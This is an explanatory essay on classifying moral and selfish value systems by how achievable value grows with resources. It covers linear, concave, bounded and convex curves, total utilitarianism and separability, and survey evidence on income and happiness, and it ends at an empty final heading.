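# Classifying value systems by the shape of their returns to resources

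## How the value of a future can depend on the resources used

People who want the future to go well can disagree about how big a good future has to be. On some moral views, one peaceful and prosperous planet would already come close to the best possible future. On others, it would be a tiny fraction as good as the best, because good lives could fill billions of galaxies. Philosophers compare such views by their *returns to resources*, which describe how the greatest achievable value changes as the available matter, energy, space and time increase. Each view can be drawn as a curve on a chart, with resources on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis.

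Someone who can get nearly all the value they want from a small share of resources has little reason to gamble for more, and can leave most of the universe to other people while losing almost nothing. That would be a large loss for someone who keeps gaining value as resources increase.

### Putting a number on a future

Drawing a curve of value against resources requires a number for the value of each future, but ranking futures only puts them in order. The usual way to get numbers is to rank gambles between outcomes too. A *value function* gives each outcome a number so that the better of any two gambles always has the higher probability-weighted average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if the ranking of gambles meets four conditions. Any two gambles must be comparable. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then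 A must be at least as good as C. Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, at the same probability, must not reverse their order. And no outcome may be so good or so terrible that even the faintest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The zero and the unit of the resulting scale can be chosen freely, as with temperature. *No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, sets extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future" at 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value succeeds it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

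With those two points fixed, the value of any other future is the probability p at which it is exactly as good as a gamble that brings the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call futures worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and those worth more than 0.9 "near-best", or eutopias.

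A future worth only 0.1 on this scale may still be wonderful, full of people delighted to be alive. But anyone who gives it that value has to hold that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, would be better than having that future for certain. Considering such gambles is a way to check whether someone really believes that a civilisation spread over the galaxies would be a million times better than a happy Earth.

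The method leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared. It also addresses only which prospect is better, not what anyone may do. A person can think the gamble is better and still believe it would be wrong to stake everyone's life on it.

### Worth and usefulness

Economists have long observed that an extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. But the value of a whole future need not have the same diminishing returns to resources, because more resources can support more people as well as richer ones.

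The value of a future can grow in proportion to the resources used even if each person's wellbeing has sharply diminishing returns. Suppose that a person with an amount c of resources has wellbeing ln(c/c₀), where c₀ is the amount at which life is neither good nor bad, and that the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If n people share a stock R equally, the total is n × ln(R/(n × c₀)). If n is fixed, this total grows only with the logarithm of R. If n can vary, the total is greatest when each person has about 2.7 times c₀, and it then equals about R/(2.7 × c₀). Doubling R then doubles both the best population size and the total value.

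Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the same distinction in a note to their essay, which also appears in MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025). They grant that, at familiar scales, most goods become less useful as their supply grows, but their classification concerns the value that those goods serve. Returns to resources therefore depend on the best possible use of those resources. In symbols, V(R) is the greatest v(x) among the outcomes x that a stock R makes possible, where v is the value function. Any actual future lies on or below that curve. It would lie below the curve if, for example, a civilisation settled the whole galaxy and filled it with things of no value, as one might.

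The formula applies to both prudential value (how good an outcome is for a particular person) and moral value (how good it is overall). One person can have a different curve for each. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what may happen if machines outthink people, Nick Bostrom suggested that ordinary selfish preferences are fairly easy to satisfy, while to a utilitarian a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one, because they could hold a billion times as many happy lives.

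Bostrom was less sure that selfish preferences would keep showing diminishing returns to resources. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. But with a thousand times more money, a mind running on a computer could buy a thousand times more computation and perhaps a thousand times more subjective life, so extra money would keep buying something it badly wants. Even then there is a limit, because each moment of a life has to build on earlier ones, and physics limits how much sequential computation a given amount of matter can perform. Bostrom also guessed that most people would prefer 2,000 extra years of life for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, though the gamble averages 3,000. If he is right, lifespan itself has diminishing value for most people, regardless of how much of it money can buy.

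### The two ends of the scale

The *affectable universe* is the part of the cosmos that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. It is smaller than the part astronomers can see, because the expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it contains 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. Other estimates are lower, such as the figure of about 4 billion colonisable galaxies in the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, the matter and energy within reach would allow at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to emulate 10⁵⁸ human lives.

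Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* is near the other end of the scale. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or off it as they choose, all of them very happy. They may do nearly anything that harms nobody, and they can join whichever of many cultures suits them. Science advances without putting the world at risk, negotiation has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and artificial beings suffer very little. All of this fits inside our solar system, so it needs roughly the resources of one star. MacAskill remarks that it is also close to what people tend to imagine when asked for a utopia, which makes it a useful marker. If someone values common-sense utopia above 0.5, more than half of their curve's rise comes from the first star's resources.

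### The shapes

Let R be the number of stars in use and N the total number of stars, 10²². Let the best use of all N stars have a value of 1.

The simplest curve is *linear*, V = R/N, a straight line from the bottom left corner of the chart to the top right. Doubling the resources doubles the value that can be achieved. No real view follows the line exactly, since a larger civilisation may gain from specialisation and trade, or lose from distance. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these effects fade at very large scales, where one region of space is much like another.

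On a *concave* curve, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. An example is V = ln(1+R)/ln(1+N), which rises steeply at first, then more and more slowly, but never becomes flat. Because the values are defined by preferences over gambles, a concave curve also implies aversion to risk. Bostrom's example is a choice between one galaxy for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. The expected number of galaxies is the same, so the two options are equally good on a linear view, but the certain galaxy is better on a concave view. Bostrom thought most people would much prefer the certain galaxy.

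A *bounded* value function never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however many resources are used. For example, if R is the number of stars used, V = R/(R+1) approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the first star gets it halfway there. A logarithmic value function has no ceiling, so its value is limited only by the number of stars available.

A *threshold-shaped* curve rises until resources reach a certain level, T, and then gains little or nothing. The drawn curve is a straight line, V = R/T, up to T and a flat line, V = 1, beyond it. In a harsher version, V jumps from 0 just below T to 1 just above it.

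On a *convex* curve, each extra unit of resources adds more value than the one before. With V = (R/N)², for example, doubling the resources quadruples the value. The curve stays low for most of the chart and rises steeply towards the right-hand edge. On this view, the lottery ticket for a billion galaxies is better than the certain galaxy.

On some views, more resources add no value, so V = 0 throughout. On others, using more resources does harm. The greatest value that a stock of resources allows can't fall as the stock grows, because a civilisation can always leave a star alone. To show harm, the chart must instead plot value against the number of stars that people actually settle. *Negative* returns are a downward line on this second chart, for instance V = −kR, where R is the number of stars settled and k is the harm per star.

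These labels overlap. The ramp with its shelf is concave and bounded as well as threshold-shaped.

### One star, one galaxy, all the stars

One way to compare the curves is by a view's *satiation point*, the amount of resources at which value, according to that view, reaches 90% of its maximum. A view is *satiable* if its satiation point is a tiny share of all reachable resources, and *resource-hungry* if it is most of them. The values below are each formula's results for one star and for the 10¹¹ stars of a galaxy roughly like the Milky Way. The square root is included as a second example of a concave curve.

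| Shape | Formula | One star | Milky Way | Satiation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R/N | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 90% of all stars |
| Concave (logarithm) | ln(1+R)/ln(1+N) | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.6% of all stars |
| Concave (square root) | √(R/N) | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000003 | 81% of all stars |
| Bounded | R/(R+1) | 0.5 | almost 1 | 9 stars |
| Threshold at one star | R up to 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 of a star |
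| Convex (square) | (R/N)² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻²² | 95% of all stars |

For the linear case, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, while the table gives one 100-billionth. The figures differ because they divide by the number of galaxies, and on their counts an average galaxy has five times the 10¹¹ stars assumed here. This difference does not affect the argument, and the size of the universe matters little too. With 4 billion galaxies, and so a fifth of the stars, the Milky Way's value under the logarithm is 0.52 instead of 0.5.

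Both concave rows have diminishing returns, which people often confuse with being easily satisfied. On the square-root view, returns diminish from the first star onwards, but it still takes 81% of the reachable universe to get 90% of the value of the whole. Being certain of getting the Milky Way is worth three millionths of the value of the whole.

The logarithm bends far more sharply than the square root, but its satiation point is still 0.6% of all stars, or about 126 million of the 20 billion galaxies. One star is worth 0.014, so on this view a 2% chance of the whole universe, with a 98% chance of extinction, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people who say their values have diminishing returns would accept that trade.

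The logarithm also depends on a hidden choice of unit. The formula in the table starts to flatten at around one star. If it started to flatten at around one galaxy, with R/10¹¹ and N/10¹¹ in place of R and N, the Milky Way would be worth 0.027 instead of 0.5, and the satiation point would rise to about 8% of all stars.

Knowing that a value function is bounded also tells us little unless we know at what scale the curve bends. If we replace R/(R+1) with R/(R+N), the ceiling lies far above what one galaxy can achieve. When we rescale this curve so that all the stars are again worth 1, it is still bounded, but its satiation point is 82% of all stars, and the Milky Way is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, only about twice its value on the linear view.

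If the chart were a kilometre wide, with all 10²² stars along the bottom, the Milky Way would be ten nanometres from the left edge, far less than the width of a hair. By that point, the bounded and threshold curves have stopped rising, the logarithmic curve is halfway up, and the linear curve has barely risen. The logarithmic curve reaches its satiation point about six metres from the left edge.

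### From "resource-satiable" to "fussy"

The classification grew out of Bostrom's argument that rival teams racing to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, should agree in advance to share the gains. Part of his argument appealed to self-interest. The observable universe holds more than one empty galaxy for every living person, so a small guaranteed share would give most people nearly everything they want, and they have more to fear from ending up with nothing than to gain from a larger share. (Counting only reachable galaxies, an estimate of 20 billion gives about two and a half per person, and an estimate of 4 billion gives about half of one.) He thought people would prefer a guaranteed share at much smaller scales too, since most would rather have a billionth of the Earth's resources than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the planet.

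Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* works only for preferences he calls "resource-satiable", an idea he credits to 2010 work by Carl Shulman. He contrasted these with theories that add up value across lives, which are linear in resources. He also noted that some selfish wants cannot be satiated. Many people care about rank, and if several of them each want to top the list of the world's richest, no amount of resources can satisfy them all. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, concludes that diminishing returns make compromise easier than one might expect, but cautions that returns may diminish less in future. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, also counts satiable desires among the things that bring rivals' goals together when resources expand greatly.

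Moorhouse and MacAskill asked how likely it is that a future without obvious catastrophe would be nearly as good as possible. They sorted value functions into linear, superlinear (convex), sublinear (concave) and bounded ones, and quickly set two groups aside. They found superlinear views very implausible, because on such views it can be worth running a high risk of extinction just to settle space slightly faster. Sublinear views without a ceiling seemed to them to combine the problems of linear and bounded views. These are reasonable grounds for excluding a view when looking for the correct moral view, but weaker grounds for leaving it out of a classification of what people might value, since people can hold an implausible view and act on it.

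Their main distinction is between "easygoing" and "fussy" views. They consider the futures that could follow if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, say with a probability below 1%. The more likely mostly-great futures are, the more easygoing the view.

Bostrom's term covers only the amount of resources needed to satisfy a view, while fussiness also covers how they are used. The amount alone makes a linear view fussy, since a mostly-great future needs more than half of the value that the reachable stars could yield. A satiable view easily gets enough resources but may still be fussy about their use. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a bounded view on which common-sense utopia is mostly-great, but good and bad things count separately, each up to its own limit.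 On this view, a civilisation that spread over all 10²² stars would lose more than half of the value within its reach if a single star's worth of resources went to bad ends.

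## Linear returns and total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. It is the standard example of a view with linear returns to resources because more resources can support more people, even though each person gains less and less from being richer.

### The best number of people

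Suppose n people share resources R equally, and let u(c) be the wellbeing of someone with resources c. Each person has R/n, so total wellbeing is n × u(R/n). If n is fixed, each further unit of R adds less wellbeing than the one before.

If n can vary, then since n = R/c, the total equals R × u(c)/c. The best policy is to give each person the amount c\* that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resource, and to create as many people as R can support at that level. Because R is only a multiplier in the total, c\* depends only on the shape of u. The greatest possible total is R × u(c\*)/c\*, and doubling R doubles it.

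When consumption per person is c\*, one more unit of resources does as much good for existing people as it would do towards supporting a new person, so u′(c\*) = u(c\*)/c\*. Below c\*, it is better to make existing people richer, and above c\*, it is better to add people.

With u(c) = ln(c/c₀), where c₀ is again the amount at which life is neither good nor bad, the condition gives c\* = e × c₀, about 2.7 times c₀. Each person then has a wellbeing of 1. A stock of 1,000c₀ supports 368 people, for a total wellbeing of 368, and a stock of 2,000c₀ supports 736 people, for a total of 736. If the population had stayed at 368, doubling the stock would have raised the total only to 623.

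The argument also works with functions other than the logarithm, but only if each life requires some minimum amount of resources. If wellbeing were √c, even the poorest life would be slightly good, and the total, √(n × R), would keep rising with n, so there would be no best population. If each life had a physical minimum, the best population would put everyone at that minimum, and total wellbeing would again be proportional to R.

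### Critical levels and priority for the worse off

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) treats total utilitarianism as one of a family of "additive" views. On these views, the value of a population is the sum of f(w) over everyone in it, where w is a person's wellbeing and f is some function. For total utilitarianism, f(w) = w.

In *critical-level utilitarianism*, f(w) = w − k, so adding a person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above k. Part of its appeal is that a positive k avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any population of excellent ones. In *prioritarianism*, f is increasing and concave, so the same gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

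The derivation above also works with f(u(c)) in place of u(c). The greatest value becomes R times the maximum of f(u(c))/c, which is still linear in R. The table below assumes logarithmic wellbeing, a critical level of 1, and a prioritarian function under which no life adds more than 1.

| View | What one person adds | Best amount per person | People supported by 1,000c₀ | Greatest value of a stock R |
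|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | w | 2.7c₀ | 368 | R/(2.7c₀) |
| Critical level of 1 | w − 1 | 7.4c₀ | 135 | R/(7.4c₀) |
| Prioritarianism | 1 − e^(−w) | 2c₀ | 500 | R/(4c₀) |

The three views disagree about how many people there should be and how rich they should be, but their curves are the same straight line once each is scaled so that the best feasible future has a value of 1. A limit on the value each life can add therefore doesn't limit total value. The exception is a critical level higher than the welfare any life could reach, because the best population would then be zero.

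Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person, is not additive. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another adds n new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. Under total utilitarianism, adding people is better once n passes about 6.7 billion. Under average utilitarianism it is never better, because the average would stay below 1.5, while raising everyone's wellbeing would bring it to 2.

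### Separability

The main argument for adding up wellbeing starts from *separability*. Teruji Thomas's chapter *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022) describes this as roughly the principle that, when comparing two outcomes, one can ignore anyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, list the assumptions that, together with separability, lead to the additive family. It must not matter which person has which level of wellbeing. Of any two populations, one must be better or they must be equally good. A change that benefits some people and harms nobody must be an improvement. Small changes in wellbeing must not cause sudden jumps in the ranking of populations.

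The same reasoning applies to places. The reachable universe can be divided into blocks so large that each is much like the others. If each block adds value independently of the others, and the best use of one block is worth b, the best use of m blocks is worth m × b. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that only linear views are separable at these scales. On a square-root view, a second block adds only 41% as much value as the first, so the value of settling a block depends on whether someone has already settled another, perhaps a billion light years away.

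Separability has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose value is the square root of total wellbeing. This ranks certain outcomes exactly as total utilitarianism does, but the curve is concave. One good region for certain is worth 1, while an even chance of three good regions or none is worth 0.87, so the certain region is better. Now suppose 100 other good regions exist far away whatever happens. The certain option is worth √101, or 10.05, and the gamble is worth the average of √103 and √100, or 10.07. The gamble is now better because of people it doesn't affect.

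*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) proves a theorem that covers both risk and population size. The theorem uses one dominance condition over chance outcomes and one over individuals to derive a value function that adds up across both, without assuming that people or societies maximise expected value.

### Whether distant lives are relevant

The best-known argument for separability is an objection to average utilitarianism that Jeff McMahan raised in 1981 and Parfit later illustrated with ancient Egypt. If the average is what matters, whether it is good to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. Tarsney and colleagues add the case of an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians of her own day, across an ocean nobody could cross, seem as irrelevant to her choice as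 the ancient Egyptians are to ours.

Perhaps, though, it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be slightly good but much worse than those of everyone else in their community. Tarsney and colleagues accept that this judgement violates separability, and they take no side on whether it is right. They argue only that it isn't implausible in the way the Egyptian case is, because the child would have morally significant relations with those people, such as trade or membership of the same political community. If the judgement is right, it is a problem for full separability but much less of one for linearity at large scales, since someone can care about inequality between neighbours and still add up the value of galaxies whose inhabitants never interact.

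Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, raised a more serious difficulty. Many people think that an additional person has more value when the population is small than when it is large, even apart from any effects on those who already exist. On principles that reflect this view, each new galaxy of people is worth less than the last. The intuition is strong when the choice is between ten people and eleven, but much weaker when the other people are forever out of reach. Learning of a crowded galaxy that nobody could ever visit would hardly seem to make human extinction less of a loss. Anyone who thinks it would has good reason to reject linear returns.

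Rejecting separability may also make less practical difference than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas proved that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones when the *background population*, the people and animals who exist whatever we do, is large enough. Suppose Z background individuals have an average wellbeing of a. Adding n people with wellbeing w changes the overall average by n(w − a)/(Z + n). If Z is far larger than n, this is almost exactly n(w − a)/Z, which is proportional to n. So in practice average utilitarianism becomes critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of a. Past humans and animals already far outnumber the people alive today. It is less certain whether the background population also outnumbers everyone who could ever descend from us, which probably depends on how much life exists elsewhere.

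Some philosophers also use separability to argue for fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than any certain good. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found one such argument, based on a separability principle for space and time, instructive but unpersuasive.

### Most of the stars, and the right use of them

On a linear view, a future's value is the share of reachable resources that people use, multiplied by how well they use them compared with the best possible use. A civilisation that settled 80% of the reachable stars and got 60% of the possible value from each would achieve 48% of the best possible value, just short of a mostly-great future.

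With logarithmic wellbeing, giving each person anywhere from about 1.3 to 14.5 times c₀ yields more than half of the greatest possible value, so the choice of how to divide resources between people leaves a fair amount of room for error. The choice of what kinds of beings and experiences to create may leave much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, if each region adds its value separately, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resource, and the best future would repeat that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

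They also think that value per unit of resource is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. If one use in a hundred yielded a thousand times as much value as each of the rest, a civilisation that divided its resources evenly among all hundred would get about 1.1% of the possible value.

The evidence for fat tails is suggestive at best. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have them, but social processes produce those patterns, which may be poor evidence about experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These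 ratings depend on memory, and intensity isn't the same as value. Moorhouse and MacAskill's stronger argument is that human brains are much alike, so nobody knows how good the experiences of very different minds could be. Even a modest chance that the best experiences are vastly better makes the expected distribution fat-tailed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three ways in which returns might diminish even for total utilitarians. If it is possible to create infinite value, utilitarians might use resources to raise the chance of doing so, starting with the most promising methods. They might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which civilisations that can never communicate each do something the other values because each predicts that the other will do the same. They would trade with the best partners first, so later resources would achieve less. The same would be true of bargains with anyone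 who might be simulating our world. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave the question open, but they argue that a good future would still require a very specific use of resources. And if resources can produce infinite value, more of it is still better on some ways of representing infinity, which would bring back something like the linear view.

### Selfish wants that keep growing

Linear returns don't require altruism. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. A person whose wants are linear in years of life would accept the gamble on a longer life that Bostrom thought most people would refuse.

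Someone with even a weak linear preference can spend most of a large fortune on it. Suppose a person gets 1,000 × ln(x) utility from spending x on comforts and y utility from spending y on collecting galaxies. The first 1,000 units of money go to comforts, because each adds more utility there than it would in galaxies. Every later unit goes to galaxies, so a person with a million units spends 99.9% of them on the collection.

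A common reason for hope about a very rich future is that selfish wants are easy to satisfy and altruistic ones are not, so people who are rich enough should end up giving away most of what they have. But the same reasoning favours any want with slowly diminishing returns, including a want for shrines. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, as Forethought acknowledges, because even billionaires are poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy, and they may not yet have run out of comforts to buy.

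## Diminishing returns and what people gain from income

How soon a person runs out of comforts worth buying is partly an empirical question. Economists and psychologists have asked hundreds of thousands of people how happy or satisfied they are and compared their answers with their incomes. These studies are evidence about a person's prudential curve, but not about how many people there should be.

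### How fast an extra dollar loses its worth

Economists often describe diminishing returns with the *isoelastic* function, which has one adjustable number, η (the Greek letter eta). For a person who consumes an amount c, wellbeing is

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or ln c if η = 1.

Under this function, an extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−η). If η is 0, the dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one. If η is 1, it does half as much for someone with twice the consumption and a tenth as much for someone with ten times the consumption. The higher η is, the faster the benefit of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises.

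Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They used about 212,000 ratings of happiness or life satisfaction from people aged 30 to 55, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. They found the η that best fit how ratings rose with household income, controlling for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). At 1.26, an extra dollar does 42% as much for someone with twice the income.

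Each point near the top of a rating scale might cover a wider range of feeling than the points below it, which would make returns seem to diminish faster than they do. When experimenters asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings rose more slowly than the true durations. Layard and colleagues tested for the same effect in several ways. In German data that followed the same people for years, for example, happier people's ratings varied less from year to year, as one would expect if the effect were present. Correcting for it lowered η only to 1.24.

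Estimates from other methods vary far more. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game-show contestants who were close to indifferent to risk, which implies an η near 0, and a study of insurance purchases that put η above 10. They set such evidence aside because they wanted to know how people feel, and people often mispredict their own feelings when they choose. But a value function, as defined earlier, depends on preferences between gambles, so using 1.26 as its η assumes that those preferences follow the wellbeing people would later report.

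### When there is a ceiling

If η is above 1, the term c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so wellbeing approaches 1/(η − 1) and never passes it. If η is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount (ln 2, or about 0.69). If η is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before.

When η is above 1, multiplying a person's consumption by m gives them a share 1 − m^(1−η) of all the gain that further consumption could bring them. The table shows that share for the combined estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

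| η | Consumption doubles | Rises a thousandfold | Rises a millionfold | Rise needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 10% | 67% | 89% | 1.8 million-fold |
| 1.26 | 16% | 83% | 97% | 7,000-fold |
| 1.37 | 23% | 92% | 99% | 500-fold |

Even a 1.8 million-fold rise in one person's consumption is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy, so anyone with an η in this range is satiable. An η of 1 gives the logarithmic curve from the earlier table, on which a whole galaxy gets only halfway.

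For a total utilitarian, returns to resources stay linear. Raising η from 1 to 1.26 only lowers the best amount of resources per person from 2.7 to 2.4 times the level at which life is neither good nor bad.

The surveys can barely distinguish a curve with a ceiling from one without. If the logarithm, which has no ceiling, and the η = 1.26 curve, which has one, are matched at both ends of a tenfold range of incomes, they never differ in between by more than 8% of the total gain. In the German survey, income had to quadruple to raise reported happiness by one point out of ten, so 8% of the gain from a tenfold rise is about an eighth of a point. Layard and colleagues could statistically rule out an η of 1, which is the logarithm, by pooling the surveys, but four of the six surveys had confidence intervals that included it.

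### Feeling happy and judging a life good

Surveys of wellbeing measure at least two things. *Life evaluation* is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, such as a rating of how satisfied they are. *Felt happiness*, which psychologists also call emotional or experienced wellbeing, is how good a person feels from day to day. The two can rise with income at different rates.

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that felt happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents, which included yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. The $75,000 figure was the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000. People's evaluations of their lives, however, kept rising at higher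 incomes, according to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, a review of this literature.

The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau in felt happiness either. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he reported that it rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below. He prompted 33,391 employed adults in the US on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and collected about 1.7 million answers.

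The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) grouped people by how happy they were relative to others in their income band, then compared the slopes below and above $100,000, roughly the top of Kahneman and Deaton's band after inflation. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 to 0.34. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and at the 85th it became steeper. So the plateau appeared only among the least happy 15 to 20%. Their remaining unhappiness may come from things money doesn't relieve, such as bereavement or depression.

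They traced the earlier result to its yes-or-no questions. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum, so the questions could distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not the happy from the very happy. A memory test on which every healthy person gets full marks has the same fault, since it can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people.

Even this narrower plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the joint analysis had assumed a threshold at $100,000 instead of estimating one, and had allowed happiness to jump there. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a bend fitted little better than a straight line, and any flattening came only above $200,000, where there were few people. He also suggested that extra income may affect the rich less predictably. If most of them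 use it well and a few use it badly, happiness at the bottom of the distribution could stop rising with income even though another raise would still, on average, benefit each of them.

All these effects are small. The correlation between income and average felt happiness in Killingsworth's data was 0.09, and the medians at $15,000 and at $250,000 differed by about five points out of 100. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend and less than a third of the effect of a headache. Killingsworth's participants were volunteers. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use data and a German panel survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

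The evidence against a plateau is stronger for life evaluation. In *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, income contributed most to life evaluation at about $665 a year, near the World Bank's poverty line. Its contribution shrank at higher incomes but remained positive. The title's "indefinitely" is more than any survey can show, since surveys cover only the incomes people have.

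### The very rich

Ordinary surveys include few people with very high incomes, so Killingsworth's self-published *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 US adults with two wealthy groups, of 2,129 and 49 people, who had answered nearly the same question about life satisfaction. Average satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 at low incomes and close to 6 in the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The wealthy were also clearly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

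Satisfaction rose nearly three times as much between middle incomes and the wealthy as between low and middle incomes, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on wellbeing. If low income is $22,500 a year and middle income is $75,000, then with an η of 1.26, even infinite consumption would add only 2.7 times as much wellbeing above the middle as the step from low to middle. With an η of 1, consuming a little under $3 million a year would add three times as much, and that level of consumption is plausible for a millionaire.

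But the data don't support so strong a comparison. The 49 people came from the Forbes list of the richest Americans and appear to be the same 49, each worth more than $125 million, whom psychologists picked from the 1983 list. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, in a paper on millionaires' happiness, describe that group as only somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas. Killingsworth was therefore comparing people from different decades, and the 2,129 millionaires came from around the world. Nobody asked either wealthy group about their feelings from moment to moment, so the comparison gives no direct evidence on whether felt happiness keeps rising among the very rich.

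### How much of the gain comes from the money

Most of these studies compare different people at one time, so some of the difference in happiness between rich and poor may come from things that make people both richer and happier, such as good health or a cheerful temperament. Killingsworth doubts that money alone would make most people as happy as the wealthy people he studied.

Layard and colleagues could partly check this, because the German survey and a British one had followed the same people for years. When they compared each person only with their own earlier and later answers, the link between income and happiness weakened by about a third in both countries. They attributed some of that fall to errors in reported income, which distort this kind of comparison more than others. A raise can also come with a promotion that pleases people for other reasons.

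Lotteries are a better test because chance decides who wins. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study that compared 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000, with people who had won little or nothing. The winners had more mental stress in the year they won and slightly better psychological wellbeing two years later. So money seems to do some good, but a windfall of that size is weak evidence about the effects of owning a thousand times more.

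### Why the curve may not continue

Extrapolating from today's incomes to the wealth of a spacefaring civilisation is risky, even if income causes all of the gains associated with it today. Layard and colleagues assumed that η is the same at every income, and they excluded the 5% of households with unusually high incomes and the 5% with unusually low ones. Their data therefore can't show whether η rises or falls at a thousand times the typical income.

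Rating scales also have a maximum. In Killingsworth's phone data, five points separate incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The higher income is about four doublings of the lower, so each doubling adds a little over one point. A millionfold rise is twenty doublings and would add about 25 points, which would take someone already at 80 out of 100 past the top of the scale. The wealthy groups, at nearly 6 out of 7, are close to the top of theirs, so the questionnaire could not record a tenfold improvement in their lives, if one were possible.

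How much people gain from income also depends on what money can buy. Wants that look satisfied may start to grow again when something new is for sale, such as the extra subjective life in Bostrom's example. Conversely, some things that cost money now, such as freedom from illness, might become so cheap that further wealth adds little.

The surveys compare richer people with their poorer neighbours, whereas a very rich civilisation might make everyone richer at once. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and concluded that higher absolute or relative income reduces negative emotion, but that only higher relative income increases positive emotion. If that holds elsewhere, people would benefit less from a raise that everyone else also received.

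### What people want once they are comfortable

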